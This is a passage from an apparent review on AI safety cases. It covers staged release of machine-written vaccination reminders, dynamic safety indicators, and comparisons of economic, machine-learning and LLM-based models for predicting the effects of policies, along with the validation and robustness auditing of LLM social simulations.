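The size of the second stage can also depend on the results of the first. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) describes a method in which the developer sets a harm budget and an acceptable chance of exceeding it in advance. In a simplified version, suppose the service accepts a 2.5% chance of losing more than 1,000 vaccinations during testing. If the first stage measures an effect of +0.3 points, the 95% interval extends down to −0.97, so the service can message 100,000 people. If it measures −0.5, the interval extends down to −1.77, and the service can message only about 56,000.

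In Uber's example each stage lasts one day, which works for app crashes because the data arrive quickly. If vaccination records take two months, one-day stages would send a million people their first message long before the service saw any results. The service has to wait for the records and avoid checking them too often. If it tests for a difference at the 5% level ten times as the data accumulate, it will find one by chance about 19% of the time even when none exists. Zhao and colleagues use a sequential test that stays valid however often the service checks the data, but it gives wider intervals. If effects are typically about a point, the interval at the 10% stage would be ±0.63 instead of ±0.40.

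The system also has to stay the same between stages. *Quantifying the Value of Iterative Experimentation* (2021) says that a feature should go through a new release cycle if it changes significantly. This is hard for a service that rents its language model, because the supplier may make updates that the service can't control, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out. Withdrawing a bad update could also mean restoring the old prompts and patient lists used with the previous model.

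After a full release, nobody is left for comparison. The service could instead withhold the reminders from 50,000 people chosen at random and measure the effect with a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points. If the reminders raise vaccination by 0.4 points, this group would have about 200 fewer vaccinations, a real but modest loss. As with the pilot, the comparison could still miss part of a backlash that spreads through the news.

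### A safety case that changes with the data

A safety case for a staged release has to change as results arrive. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) credits Denney and others with introducing the dynamic safety case, which engineers keep revising while a system is in use. Feakins and colleagues criticize writers on AI alignment for neglecting this upkeep. They cite Kelly, who in 2008 criticized safety cases that go out of date in a cupboard as "shelf-ware". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an open question whether safety cases suit such a fast-changing technology.

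Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, link parts of the safety case to indicators, each made up of a metric, a threshold and an exposure. In their example of autonomously taxiing aircraft, an indicator might allow at most one departure from the side of the runway per million taxi operations. For the reminders, it might allow at most five complaints per 1,000 recipients in the first 14 days. If complaints exceed that level, the service has to revisit the part of the argument that relies on patients accepting the messages.

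Some indicators record harm that has already happened, such as missed vaccinations, while others give early warning, such as complaints. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that relying only on indicators of past harm is not acceptable under UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. For vehicles, possible responses to these indicators range from lowering their speed to grounding the whole fleet. The service could similarly send fewer messages, exclude the groups that react badly, or go back to nurses' letters.

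In more recent work, Denney and others start with a prior probability that a claim is true and update it with operational data. Suppose a developer expects an effect of +0.4 points and a sceptic expects −3.5, each with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the measured effect at the 10% stage is −0.1, Bayes' rule moves their estimates to −0.09 and −0.14. The initial forecasts then matter little, at least while conditions stay the same.

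Denney and Pai describe "practical drift", in which operators gradually relax safety measures to improve performance, and the lack of accidents hides the rising risk. After a first year without incidents, the health service might double the number of messages and stop the weekly survey. Each change could look reasonable but would make the system less like the one that passed the trial.

### Harms that arrive too late

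Monitoring can fail even if nobody relaxes it. Some harms take years to appear, some are permanent before anyone notices them, and others have too many possible causes to trace to one. A patient who skips a vaccination may catch the disease before the service sees the records. If trust in health messages falls over five years, the reminders might be responsible, but so might a scandal or a change of government. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby list loss of trust in institutions among the chronic risks a society should consider, and note that a society cannot recover from some harms. Ratiu and colleagues also accept that a response to an indicator may come too late, and that nobody can guarantee in advance that early-warning indicators will predict the harm.

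A more basic difficulty is that deciding what to measure already requires ideas about cause and effect. Suppose the reminders irritate people so much that they start ignoring letters about cancer screening. Vaccination rates might stay normal, and the service would miss the harm unless it also checked screening attendance. Bloomfield and Rushby's account of aviation supports this concern, since they attribute modern aircraft accidents to failures in working out what the system had to guard against, not in checking that it met its specification. Worden (2026) also wants an outer control that can veto a neural network, but argues in *AI and World Models* that this control needs a model of the human social world to recognise harmful consequences.

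Advocates of monitoring can reply that they need much less from such a model. The service can detect a fall in vaccination among recipients without knowing whether they disliked the machine, suspected a scam or found the messages annoying. It has to know which outcomes matter and roughly when to look, but it doesn't have to predict the size of each reaction. Ratiu and colleagues also propose monitoring the indicators themselves. If vaccination fell while complaints and surveys looked normal, the service would know that its early warnings were missing something.

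If 70% of the 10,000 recipients in the first stage would normally get vaccinated and all of them refused, 7,000 vaccinations would be lost, which is below the 10,000 that the safety claim permits. The service can therefore send the first messages without forecasting how recipients will react. It only needs the weaker assumptions that the harm stays mostly among recipients, becomes visible before the next stage, and stops growing soon after the messages stop. A news story could spread the harm beyond recipients, and a slow loss of trust could make the other two assumptions false. The measurements could support a claim about vaccination this winter, but a claim about trust five years from now would still need a forecast.

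## Which kind of model predicts better when conditions change

A forecast about a new AI system concerns conditions that nobody has yet observed. A reviewer therefore needs to know how well the model transfers, meaning how accurate it is in a population, period or policy setting other than the one it was fitted on. The Lucas critique gives a reason to expect fitted patterns to break when a policy changes, and many economists hope that explicit models will hold up better. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, asks whether economic models predict less accurately than machine learning but transfer better, as is commonly expected. Several teams have tested this on real data, with conflicting results.

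### What a gamble is worth

The clearest evidence for explicit models comes from research on how people value lotteries. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) compares two economic theories with two machine-learning methods, using data on 44 groups of people from 14 papers. Participants had stated what guaranteed payment they would value as much as a given lottery, such as a 50% chance of $10. Expected utility theory, in the version used, has one adjustable number, for how strongly people dislike risk. Cumulative prospect theory has four, and allows people to misjudge probabilities and to treat losses differently from gains. The machine-learning methods were a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and kernel regression, which relies mostly on similar past cases.

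When the researchers fitted and tested the models on the same group, both machine-learning methods were more accurate than both theories in 38 of the 44 groups. On average, though, prospect theory's error was only 6% higher than the random forest's.

They then fitted each model on one group and tested it on another. To make the scores comparable, they calculated

normalised transfer error = error of the transferred model / lowest error of any method fitted to the new group.

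A score of 1 is about as good as possible, and higher scores are worse. The middle 90% of scores ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The forest sometimes transferred just as well, but its worst failures were much larger. This matters for a safety case because a reviewer has to ask how wrong the forecast could be.

The theories transferred better than the machine-learning methods when the lotteries changed, because the models then had to extrapolate. When the participants changed but the lotteries mostly stayed the same, the two transferred about equally well. The evidence for this comes from one of the 14 papers, which covered 30 groups in different countries. All but one of the groups had answered questions about the same 27 lotteries.

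Andrews and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which people value a 50% chance of $10 at $3. Suppose someone fits expected utility theory and a decision tree to this single observation, then uses each to predict how people value a lottery that pays $20 with 10% probability and $10 otherwise. The tree predicts $3, the only value in its training data, although the lottery never pays less than $10. Expected utility theory predicts just under $11, very close to the $11 that people report in the example.

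The researchers could also tell in advance when the forest would do badly. In three of the groups, every lottery offered the same prizes and only the probabilities varied. After training on one of these groups, the forest's error was about 5.5 times that of prospect theory, compared with about 1.4 times otherwise. A reviewer could make this kind of check without understanding the forest, by comparing its training data with the situation where the developer wants to use it.

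The vaccination reminders could raise the same problem. Suppose past campaigns sent patients one, two or three messages and raised uptake by 1.0, 1.6 and 1.8 points. If the health service now plans to send twelve, a decision tree will predict 1.8 points, the result for three messages, because that is the largest number in its data. An explicit formula can extrapolate, but it may do so badly. For *m* messages, the formula 1.2*m* − 0.2*m*² matches all three results, but for twelve messages it predicts a fall of 14.4 points. That prediction is not credible, because some quadratic formula will fit any three results. Prospect theory had an advantage because researchers had spent decades working out what form its equations should take.

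Lotteries are an unusually favourable subject for theory. Liang describes a measure called completeness, the share of the avoidable error that a model removes:

completeness = (error of a naive guess − error of the model) / (error of a naive guess − lowest achievable error).

If a naive guess is off by 10, a theory by 4.6 and the best possible prediction by 4, the theory achieves 90% of the possible improvement over the naive guess, so its completeness is 90%. Liang reports that economic models were nearly complete in several studies of simple lotteries and in one of how often people cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate. There is no such theory for the reminders.

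### Causal inputs without a causal model

Machine-learning researchers similarly hope that a model using only the causes of an outcome will predict better in new settings, because causes should work the same way there and mere correlations may not. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they sorted the variables by whether existing research supported a causal effect on the outcome. In a diabetes task, they counted education and former smoking as causes. They classed obesity as an arguable cause, since insulin treatment can also make people gain weight, and high blood pressure as a consequence.

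The researchers trained models on each set of variables, then tested them in a new domain, such as a different racial group in the diabetes task. In all 16 tasks, the models that used every variable were the most accurate in both the original and the new domain, allowing for statistical error. In seven tasks, the models restricted to clear causes did little more than predict the most common outcome. Five of the datasets included consequences of the outcome, and adding these to the causes improved accuracy in the new domain in all five. Algorithms designed to find stable causal patterns did no better.

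This is strong evidence against choosing variables by that rule. It is much weaker evidence about explicit causal models, because a list of causes does not specify how they work. Nastl and Hardt used the same kinds of flexible algorithm for the causal variables as for all the other variables. A random forest that uses "read the message" and "learned about the machine" as inputs is still an implicit model, whereas the reminder formula also specifies how its variables combine.

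The tasks also involved only predicting what would happen to people, and the differences between domains were mostly ones that already existed. In theory, causal variables give the best accuracy in the worst case, when someone interferes heavily with the inputs. Suppose half of a population gets vaccinated, and a model predicts which half from age alone with 65% accuracy. Adding whether each person has downloaded a vaccination certificate raises accuracy to 90%. In a region where fewer people use the certificate, accuracy might drop to 85%, still far better than using age alone. But if the health service puts a blank certificate on everybody's phone, the model that uses certificates will predict that everyone is vaccinated and be right only half the time, while the age-only model will still be right 65% of the time. Nastl and Hardt likewise found in artificial data that causal variables gave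 the best accuracy in a new domain only after a strong shift.

They suggest a simple reason why using every variable works so well in ordinary data. If two regions contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, and each kind behaves the same way in both, then the best predictor in one region is also the best in the other, and causal knowledge can't improve it.

Nastl and Hardt also point out that causal effects vary from place to place. Smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but did much less in California. Similarly, an explicit model of the reminders could get every causal link right and still fail in a new town because distrust of machines is stronger there. The developer would have to measure the size of that effect again.

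### Paying families to send children to school

Cash-transfer programmes come closer to what a safety case needs, because researchers can test predictions about a policy against a randomised trial. In 1997, Mexico's Progresa programme began an experiment in rural communities, paying poor families if they met conditions such as sending their children to school. In 2006, Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin published a structural model of the families' decisions, one that derives behaviour from assumptions about what people want and what options they have. Its predictions of school attendance were within two percentage points of the actual rate for most groups of children.

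*Evaluating Conditional Cash Transfer Policies with Machine Learning Methods* (Chen, 2018) compared that structural model with five machine-learning algorithms. All five predicted attendance one period ahead with a lower average error than the structural model across eight groups of children. The algorithms' largest error was 6.7 points, compared with 8.4 for the structural model. The structural model did better in the four middle groups, while machine learning improved predictions most for teenagers who had finished primary school but fallen behind.

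The ranking reversed in a long simulation, in which each model had to predict families' income, pregnancies and children's school results as well as attendance. The structural model's errors stayed within 10 points, while some of the algorithms were wrong by as much as 30. One reason was that only 489 of the 3,780 households used for training had a pregnancy. A model that never predicted one would have been right 87% of the time, but a simulation built on it would leave out children who should have been born. A simulation of the reminders could go wrong in the same way, because if a hostile news story has a 10% chance of appearing, a model that never predicts one will be right 90% of the time.

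Chen concludes that the problem Lucas identified was very mild in this case. But the errors above are in attendance rates, not in the grant's effect. The result also comes from a policy that is easy to relate to ordinary life, since families already know what to do with extra money.

Structural models make use of this. Gechter, Samii and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Ex Ante Counterfactual Predictions Using Ex Post Causal Inference*, explain the idea, which they take from later work by Todd and Wolpin. Let *n* be a family's income apart from the child's earnings, *e* what the child could earn, and *g* a grant for attending school. If *y* is 1 when the child attends and 0 when the child works, the family can spend

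n + e(1 − y) + gy = (n + g) + (e − g)(1 − y).

A school grant changes a family's options in the same way as a higher income combined with a lower wage for the child. Suppose a family has 100 a month, the child could earn 30, and a grant pays 10 if the child attends school. The family will have 110 if the child attends school and 130 if the child works. Another family with an income of 110, whose child could earn 20, faces the same choice without a grant. Researchers can compare such families to predict the effect of a grant that nobody has ever paid, if they assume that better-off families do not differ in other ways that affect schooling.

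Gechter and colleagues tested methods that used the Mexican experiment to recommend which children in Morocco should be eligible for a similar grant. The methods could also use data on Moroccan families who had not received the grant. The researchers judged the recommendations against a Moroccan trial, scoring them by the gain in enrolment minus the cost of the grants. They valued a year's grant for a child of six or seven at 9% of a year of schooling. If the grant raised attendance among such children from 98% to 100%, for example, the gain of 2 percentage points would not cover the cost of 9. The table shows how four methods scored.

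| Method | Recommendation or prediction | Score in Morocco |
|---|---|---|
| Mexican effects by age and sex | Pay for 13% of children | 6.5 points better than paying for every child |
| Random forest with more variables | Pay for a larger share | Significantly worse than using age and sex |
| Flexible structural model based on the equation above | Overestimated the size of effects | Only slightly better than paying for every child |
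| Structural model that includes future decisions | Pay for almost nobody | No significant difference from using age and sex |

Neither explicit nor implicit models were generally better. The two best methods were a simple table of past effects and a detailed model of family decisions. The random forest detected differences between children that may have been specific to the Mexican programme, and the flexible structural model was too sensitive to noise.

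Even the good result for the detailed model is hard to interpret. The grant was barely worth its cost for any group of Moroccan children, so an adviser who rejected the whole programme without using a model would have scored about the same. The paper also describes its results as preliminary, and they cover only one pair of countries, although the team had data from seven programmes.

### What changed in each test

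These comparisons can all be correct because they involved different changes and different ways of scoring the models. The table matches each change with a similar one in the reminder example.

| Comparison | What changed | What the models had to get right | A similar change for the reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrews and colleagues | The participants and often the lotteries | The value people put on a lottery | Sending twelve messages instead of three |
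| Nastl and Hardt | The population or institution | Which people would have an outcome | Predicting uptake in another town |
| Chen | The period, within a grant programme | School attendance | Predicting next year's uptake in an existing campaign |
| Gechter and colleagues | The country | Which children were worth paying for | Copying a campaign that worked abroad |

If the service only wants to predict uptake in another town, Nastl and Hardt's results favour a learned model that uses all the available data. For a change like the one from three messages to twelve, the lottery results favour an explicit model, if a well-tested theory supports it. Switching from nurses to a machine does not closely resemble any of these changes. The developer would have to express the switch in terms of something patients have already experienced, as Todd and Wolpin did with the grant. For example, many patients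 already get automated texts from a dentist, and the service could measure how they respond. The service would then be assuming that a machine's message about vaccination has the same effect as one about a check-up, which a reviewer could dispute.

None of the four comparisons involves a public reaction that spreads. In the lottery experiments, the models predicted each person's valuation separately. Gechter and colleagues assume that one child's grant does not affect any other child's enrolment, and leave cases where it does for later work. A backlash that grows through news coverage would break that assumption, as would most society-wide reactions to a widely used AI system. The scores of 2.62 and 6.42 therefore do not estimate how far wrong each kind of model might be about the public.

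Andrews and colleagues note that their method assumes the old and new settings are random draws from the same collection, and that this is unlikely to be true of the periods before and after a policy change.

### Language models and real policy changes

An LLM may also transfer better than a random forest because it has learned from text about many more settings. The forest in the lottery study learned from one group at a time, and the gap between it and prospect theory narrowed when the researchers trained both on three groups. However, Andrews and colleagues could predict the forest's failures because they knew which lotteries it had trained on. A reviewer usually can't search an LLM's training text, and it would be hard to define which parts count as covering a machine-written reminder.

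*HouseholdBench* (2026) tests how well LLMs predict changes in households' work and spending, and notes that earlier research had not examined whether LLMs can predict responses to real changes in economic policy. Some of its tasks cover events such as a stimulus payment or the loss of a job. Most of the LLMs did better than a forecast of no change, including on these tasks. The most accurate method was a gradient-boosted tree, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. It was 19% better than the no-change forecast on numerical questions. This shows that an LLM's broad training need not make it the best implicit model for predicting household behavior. It is not evidence for explicit causal models, because the gradient-boosted tree is also a learned model.

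*HouseholdBench* also contains some evidence that learned models can transfer. Further training on other household questions improved forecasts on the policy tasks, which the researchers had kept out of that training. But stimulus payments and job losses are familiar events, and an LLM's training text probably includes many accounts of how people coped with them, while there are no such accounts for machine-written reminders sent to a whole population.

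Agent-based models, in which many simulated people follow rules the modeller has written, are another explicit alternative. Koaik and colleagues explain that the modeller must anticipate every relevant factor, which limits where such models are useful. They also observe that researchers usually check whether LLM simulations look plausible or agree with controlled experiments, without measuring how accurately they predict real events.

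*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) uses a design closer to what a safety case would need. The researchers change the number, position or source of certain posts shown to simulated users, who see 40 posts at each of 20 steps. They check an intervention's simulated effect against a field experiment with people. The paper describes LLM agents as a clear improvement on rule-based ones but still "recognizably unhuman" at best, a phrase it takes from Zeng and others.

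*How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) defines an LLM's "equivalent sample size" as the smallest amount of training data with which another method, which can be a structural model, predicts at least as well. A developer could use this measure to compare the two kinds of model on one scale. If an explicit model needs data on 5,000 patients to match the LLM, the LLM's equivalent sample size is 5,000, and a health service that already has data on 40,000 patients gains little from the LLM. But the measure depends on where the data come from, so the same LLM's equivalent sample size could be 5,000 in an ordinary year and zero after a scandal about automated messages.

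Combining the two kinds may work better than choosing between them. *Teaching Economics to the Machines* describes a neural network trained first on artificial data from a structural model and then on real data. The network priced options, which give the holder the right to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price, substantially more accurately than both the structural model and purely data-driven methods. The theory can be partly wrong, because the real data can correct it. The drawback for a safety case is that the result is another neural network. A reviewer could read the original theory but couldn't tell how much of it remained after training on the real data.

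A fair test of transfer to new policies would need many past changes, each with data from before the change and a measured effect after it. Andrews and colleagues say their method extends to this case if these before-and-after pairs are random draws from the same collection. With *n* such pairs, the probability that the next error is no larger than the largest so far is at least *n*/(*n* + 1), so 19 pairs would give at least 95%. Health services could use changes such as the move from letters to text messages, if they had run a trial each time. An explicit model could forecast each effect using only data from before the change, but it is much harder to restrict an LLM in this way.

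## Whether testing outputs can replace inspecting assumptions

Few developers have nineteen past policy changes to test a simulation on. They are more likely to have survey data, so they check whether simulated people answer as real people do. If matching survey answers were good evidence that a simulation predicts treatment effects, a reviewer who couldn't read a model's assumptions might not need to.

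### Realistic answers and wrong effects

*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tests this with data from a climate experiment. The experiment's organisers randomly assigned 59,508 people in 62 countries to a control group or one of 11 interventions, such as reading that 99% of climate scientists agree on the cause of global warming. They then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and how many trees each person earned by completing an online task.

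Three language models predicted each participant's answers from a profile of that person and the text of any intervention the person had seen. Li and Ji calculated two errors on a scale from 0 to 100. The response error is the average gap between a person's simulated and real scores. The treatment-effect error is the gap between the simulated and measured effects of an intervention. Li and Ji also compared the language models with two simple regressions.

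| | Three language models | Two regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Average response error | 24.3 to 26.1 | 23.0 to 23.7 |
| Average treatment-effect error | 8.7 to 9.4 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

On average, the language models' response errors were 1.07 times those of the regressions, but their treatment-effect errors were 2.10 times as large. These ratios can differ this much because response error mostly reflects differences between individuals that no model can predict. A safety case for the vaccination reminders depends on a treatment effect of about 1 point, but a simulation that left out an effect of that size would increase a response error of about 24 points by at most about 1 point.

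The ratio of 2.10 is hard to interpret, though, because Li and Ji fitted the regressions to participants in the same experiment, so the regressions did not forecast anything. According to the methods section, they fitted a separate regression for each intervention. If so, each regression was fitted to data from people who had already received that intervention. A note in the supplement, however, describes models fitted to all the participants together. If those models had no variable for the intervention, they would predict almost no effect, and the language models would have done worse than a guess that none of the interventions works.

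The measured effects are also noisy, because each country had on average only about 80 people per intervention. If scores for the tree-planting task have a standard deviation of about 40 points, chance alone would typically put a country's measured effect about 6 points from the true effect. Even a perfect forecast would therefore have had a large error. Noise may also help explain why the two kinds of error had a correlation of only 0.10 across countries.

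The study's test of prompts is its most useful part for a safety case. Li and Ji chose prompts using only the control group, because a developer has no data on treated people before launching an intervention. The prompt with the lowest response error gave the model real answers from six similar people. Using it for the whole experiment increased the treatment-effect error in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For one model, the error on the tree-planting task rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A second prompt, which had the model reason through a psychological theory of values and norms, reduced the treatment-effect error in eight of the nine combinations, but a developer choosing prompts by response error would have rejected it.

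In two further experiments, the prompt with real answers reduced both errors once and changed neither by much the other time. But in both experiments, the theory-based prompt had the highest response error and the lowest treatment-effect error.

The models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, all small models from 2024 and 2025. Li and Ji acknowledge that larger or newer models might do better. A better model could have smaller errors of both kinds, but the developer would still have to measure the second kind separately, because a good score on the first does not rule out the second.

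### The same persona in a different format

A developer might instead test whether the result survives small changes to the simulation. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of simulated players play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Every player had the same persona, a strategic person who wants the highest payoff. The researchers changed only whether the persona was written as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table.

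When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played both sides, players with the bulleted persona cooperated 76 percentage points less often than players with the paragraph version. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), a follow-up by the same team, reports that GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with the paragraph and 23.0% with the list. It also reports a gap of 7.7 points between DeepSeek's two most different formats, larger than the earlier 1 point. The researchers judged that the three versions of the persona mean the same thing, and the results are less alarming if they don't.

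Interaction changed the size of the gap. Switching from paragraph to list moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against opponents with fixed strategies, and by 75 when two copies of the model played each other. For DeepSeek, interaction made the gap smaller. A developer who tested simulated patients one at a time would therefore not learn how sensitive the simulation becomes once the patients talk to each other.

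Ye and colleagues propose TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations), a list of eight kinds of change to a simulation's design and five to how the same design appears to the language model. The table groups these changes and adds examples for the reminders.

| Part of TRAILS | What the auditor changes | An example for the reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Design: individuals | The language model, and each person's description, beliefs and memory | Let recipients remember last year's letters |
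| Design: interaction | Who interacts with whom, and how the intervention reaches them | Let recipients discuss the message with neighbours |
| Design: whole system | The network or institutions, and the size and mix of the population | Add a local newspaper |
| Representation | The format, order and wording of instructions, the presentation of past events, and the sequence of turns | Put the same patient profile in a table |

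Using an audit card, the researcher then states a claim, decides which changes are relevant to it, and records in advance what would count as preserving it. After running the tests, the researcher reports the results and narrows the claim if necessary. If putting the patient profiles in a table moves the simulated effect of the reminders from +0.4 to −1.3, the safety claim is "implementation-sensitive", because the layout of a profile has nothing to do with real patients. A move from +0.4 to −0.3 would leave the claim intact. If the claim fails only in towns with a hostile newspaper, it is "scope-limited", and the developer could restrict it to other towns.

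Ye and colleagues demand the strongest audits for claims about policies and interventions, which include nearly any claim in a safety case. They accept that auditors cannot test everything. It would take 3,000 runs to test two alternatives for each of the 12 kinds of change other than the language model, one at a time, with four language models and 30 runs each. Testing every combination would require more than 500,000 versions of the simulation for each model. They recommend that auditors test the changes most likely to affect the claim and report which ones they left out.

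An audit's results can be fragile. In a simulated social network, the first paper found that GPT-5.2's results depended on how many posts each user saw but not on how often users became active. The follow-up found the reverse. The researchers may have changed their settings between the papers. Even so, a developer who revises a simulation can't assume the old audit still applies.

### Changing a prompt and changing an assumption

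If the developer runs 25 versions of the reminder simulation and every result lies between +0.1 and +0.7 points, the result does not depend on which of those versions is used. But all 25 may share the same wrong assumption about people, as repeated runs of one version may. Similarly, DeepSeek's output changed little when the format changed, but that stability is not evidence that people would cooperate at the same rate.

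In the explicit formula, the reviewer can change *d*, the drop in uptake among people who learn about the machine, without changing anything else. With a prompt, the reviewer could tell the language model that people strongly dislike automated messages, but can't know how much this changes *d* or whether it also changes how many simulated patients read the message.

Li and Ji tried something similar. Among the real participants, belief in climate change and willingness to act on it were barely correlated (0.11). In GPT-4o-mini's simulation the correlation was 0.39, as if people who changed their minds would also change their behaviour. Li and Ji therefore added a note to the prompt saying that behaviour often changes less than opinions do. The note addressed the right assumption but did not reliably correct it. The error in the predicted effect on tree planting fell by about 2 points for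 the message about scientific consensus, hardly changed for a message about changing social norms, and rose by about 8 points for an exercise in which people imagined their future selves.

Li and Ji also paraphrased three of the interventions, removed their persuasive content, and finally reversed their arguments. The predicted effects on beliefs and policy support generally moved in the expected direction, but the predicted effects on tree planting followed no clear pattern. An auditor could similarly reverse the reminders so that they argue vaccination is pointless. If the simulation still predicted a rise of 0.4 points, the developer would have to discard it. A predicted fall would show that the simulation responds to the content of the message, but not that the size of the response is right.

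Changing the simulation's design comes closer to changing its assumptions. An auditor who lets simulated recipients talk to their neighbours is testing an assumption about how news travels, and can read that assumption in the simulation's code. But how the recipients react to what they hear still depends on the language model's weights. Replacing the model changes all the assumptions about reactions at once, so the auditor can't tell which one caused a different result.

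### Different mechanisms with the same result

Equifinality means that different mechanisms can produce the same overall pattern. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, explain that simulations of interacting people can therefore show one way a pattern might arise, but not that it arose that way.

Suppose the health service has run three reminder campaigns for the same patients, with measured effects of +1.0, +0.4 and −0.2 points. One explanation is fatigue, with each campaign working 0.6 points less well than the one before. Another is that news about the machine is spreading. The effects would be the same if persuasion always added 1.0 points, *d* were 6 points, and the share who knew about the machine rose from 0 to 10% to 20%.

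The service now plans to send the messages in another part of the same city, to people who have never received one. If fatigue caused the decline, the effect should be +1.0, because these people are not yet tired of the messages. If the news caused it, and 20% of these people have also heard the news, the effect will be −0.2. A simulation that reproduced all three past results perfectly could still be wrong about the new plan by 1.2 points if it contains the wrong mechanism.

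Explicit models have this problem too, since both explanations here are explicit and both fit. But a reviewer can read them, see where they disagree, and ask for a small trial with new recipients before the service expands. With an LLM simulation, the reviewer first has to work out which mechanism is operating inside it.

*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) proposes testing a suspected mechanism by intervening on it. In the reminder example, the developer could stop the simulated recipients from communicating. If the decline then disappeared, the spread of news would be its cause in the simulation. The paper also checks whether the estimated effect is stable across models and wordings, and whether records of the agents' actions show the expected events in the expected order. These tests provide better evidence than a matching curve, but they identify the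 mechanism only in the simulation, and real patients may have stopped responding for another reason.

### Believable people

Much of the published research uses weaker tests than these. In *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026), Zhao, Pham and Vincent report that 22 of the 35 papers in Larooij and Törnberg's review used believability as their main form of validation. People or language models judged whether the simulated people's behavior seemed human.

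Current models pass such tests easily. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, cite an experiment in which judges talked to a person and a language model and had to pick the person. When the model was GPT-4.5, judges mistook it for the person 73% of the time. A simulated patient that convincing could still keep appointments much more often than real patients do. Larooij and Törnberg instead recommend judging a simulation by its operational validity, meaning whether its output is accurate enough for its purpose in the situations it is intended for. They conclude that even the most rigorous validation they reviewed did not adequately establish operational validity.

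Judges who look at one person at a time also can't tell whether the simulated population is varied enough. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies. Most compared their results with real data, but fewer than half checked how much the simulated people differed from one another. Most of those that did found that they varied less than real people. The simulated people tended to behave like an average person.

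A simulation that makes every patient average could miss a backlash that a few unusual patients would start, even if the average is correct. In threshold models, which go back to the sociologist Mark Granovetter, each person joins a protest once enough others have joined. Suppose 100 patients would complain about the reminders after 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99 others had complained. The first complains unprompted, which is enough for the second, and eventually all 100 complain. If every patient instead needed 50 others to complain first, the average would be almost the same, but nobody would complain.

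Zhao and colleagues see a deeper problem in using a simulation to predict what an intervention would do after testing only whether the simulation reproduces a pattern. They borrow an example from the philosopher Carl Craver, who notes that two sticks with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, though most people don't multiply that way. Studying the sticks would reveal nothing about how tiredness affects mental arithmetic, however accurate their answers.

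Their scale has four levels. At level 0, a simulation runs but has no stated target. At level 1, it reproduces a defined pattern. At level 2, the modeller also states how the parts of the simulation correspond to causes in the world. At level 3, evidence supports that correspondence. For the reminders, reaching level 2 would mean stating that a simulated recipient stands for a patient and that the language model's training data contain the relevant facts about how patients react. A reviewer could then ask for evidence of both.

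Zhao and colleagues say that a level 1 model cannot be used to test interventions. This seems too strong, because GPT-4 predicted the effects of many interventions in survey experiments without anyone stating a mechanism. They accept that comparison with real outcomes may be enough for situations that someone has tested or can test. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how similar new interventions must be to tested ones for this comparison to be enough.

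### Searching the network for its assumptions

If the assumptions are somewhere in the weights, researchers may be able to extract them. Richens and colleagues give a theoretical reason to think so in *General agents contain world models* (2025), where they prove that any sufficiently capable agent that can pursue a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that involve chance and to those the agent sees only in part.

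An agent's choices can reveal what it expects. Suppose an agent can bet that fewer than 60 of the next 100 patients will keep their appointments, or that at least 60 will. If it reliably makes the better bet at this cut-off and at others, such as 55 or 65, an observer can estimate what share of patients it expects to come. Richens and colleagues include an algorithm for recovering a world model and suggest that future work could adapt it to larger and more general environments.

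The proof does not apply straightforwardly to the reminder simulation. It infers that an agent has an accurate model of its environment from the agent's success at many goals there, and a language model that plays patients has not shown that it can bring about many different outcomes among real patients. An agent could also excel at its training goals without an accurate picture of a public backlash, if none of those goals depended on one. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about models that keep only what a task requires. Such a model may treat two situations as the same for predicting rewards even though they differ in something that matters for safety.

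Tests of what generative models have learned are less encouraging. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied games, logic puzzles and navigation, which all have fixed rules, so each model could be compared with the truth. The tests build on a theorem from formal language theory. In navigation, for example, the same onward journeys should be possible after any two routes that end at the same street corner. If a model allows different journeys after the two routes, it has no coherent map, even if nearly every turn it suggests is legal.

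The models did well on existing tests but much worse on these. They also failed on tasks only slightly different from ones they handled well. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) concludes from this that passing a test at each step does not guarantee coherence over a long sequence. In a simulation where patients react to months of messages and news, a developer who checks only the first reaction may therefore miss later contradictions.

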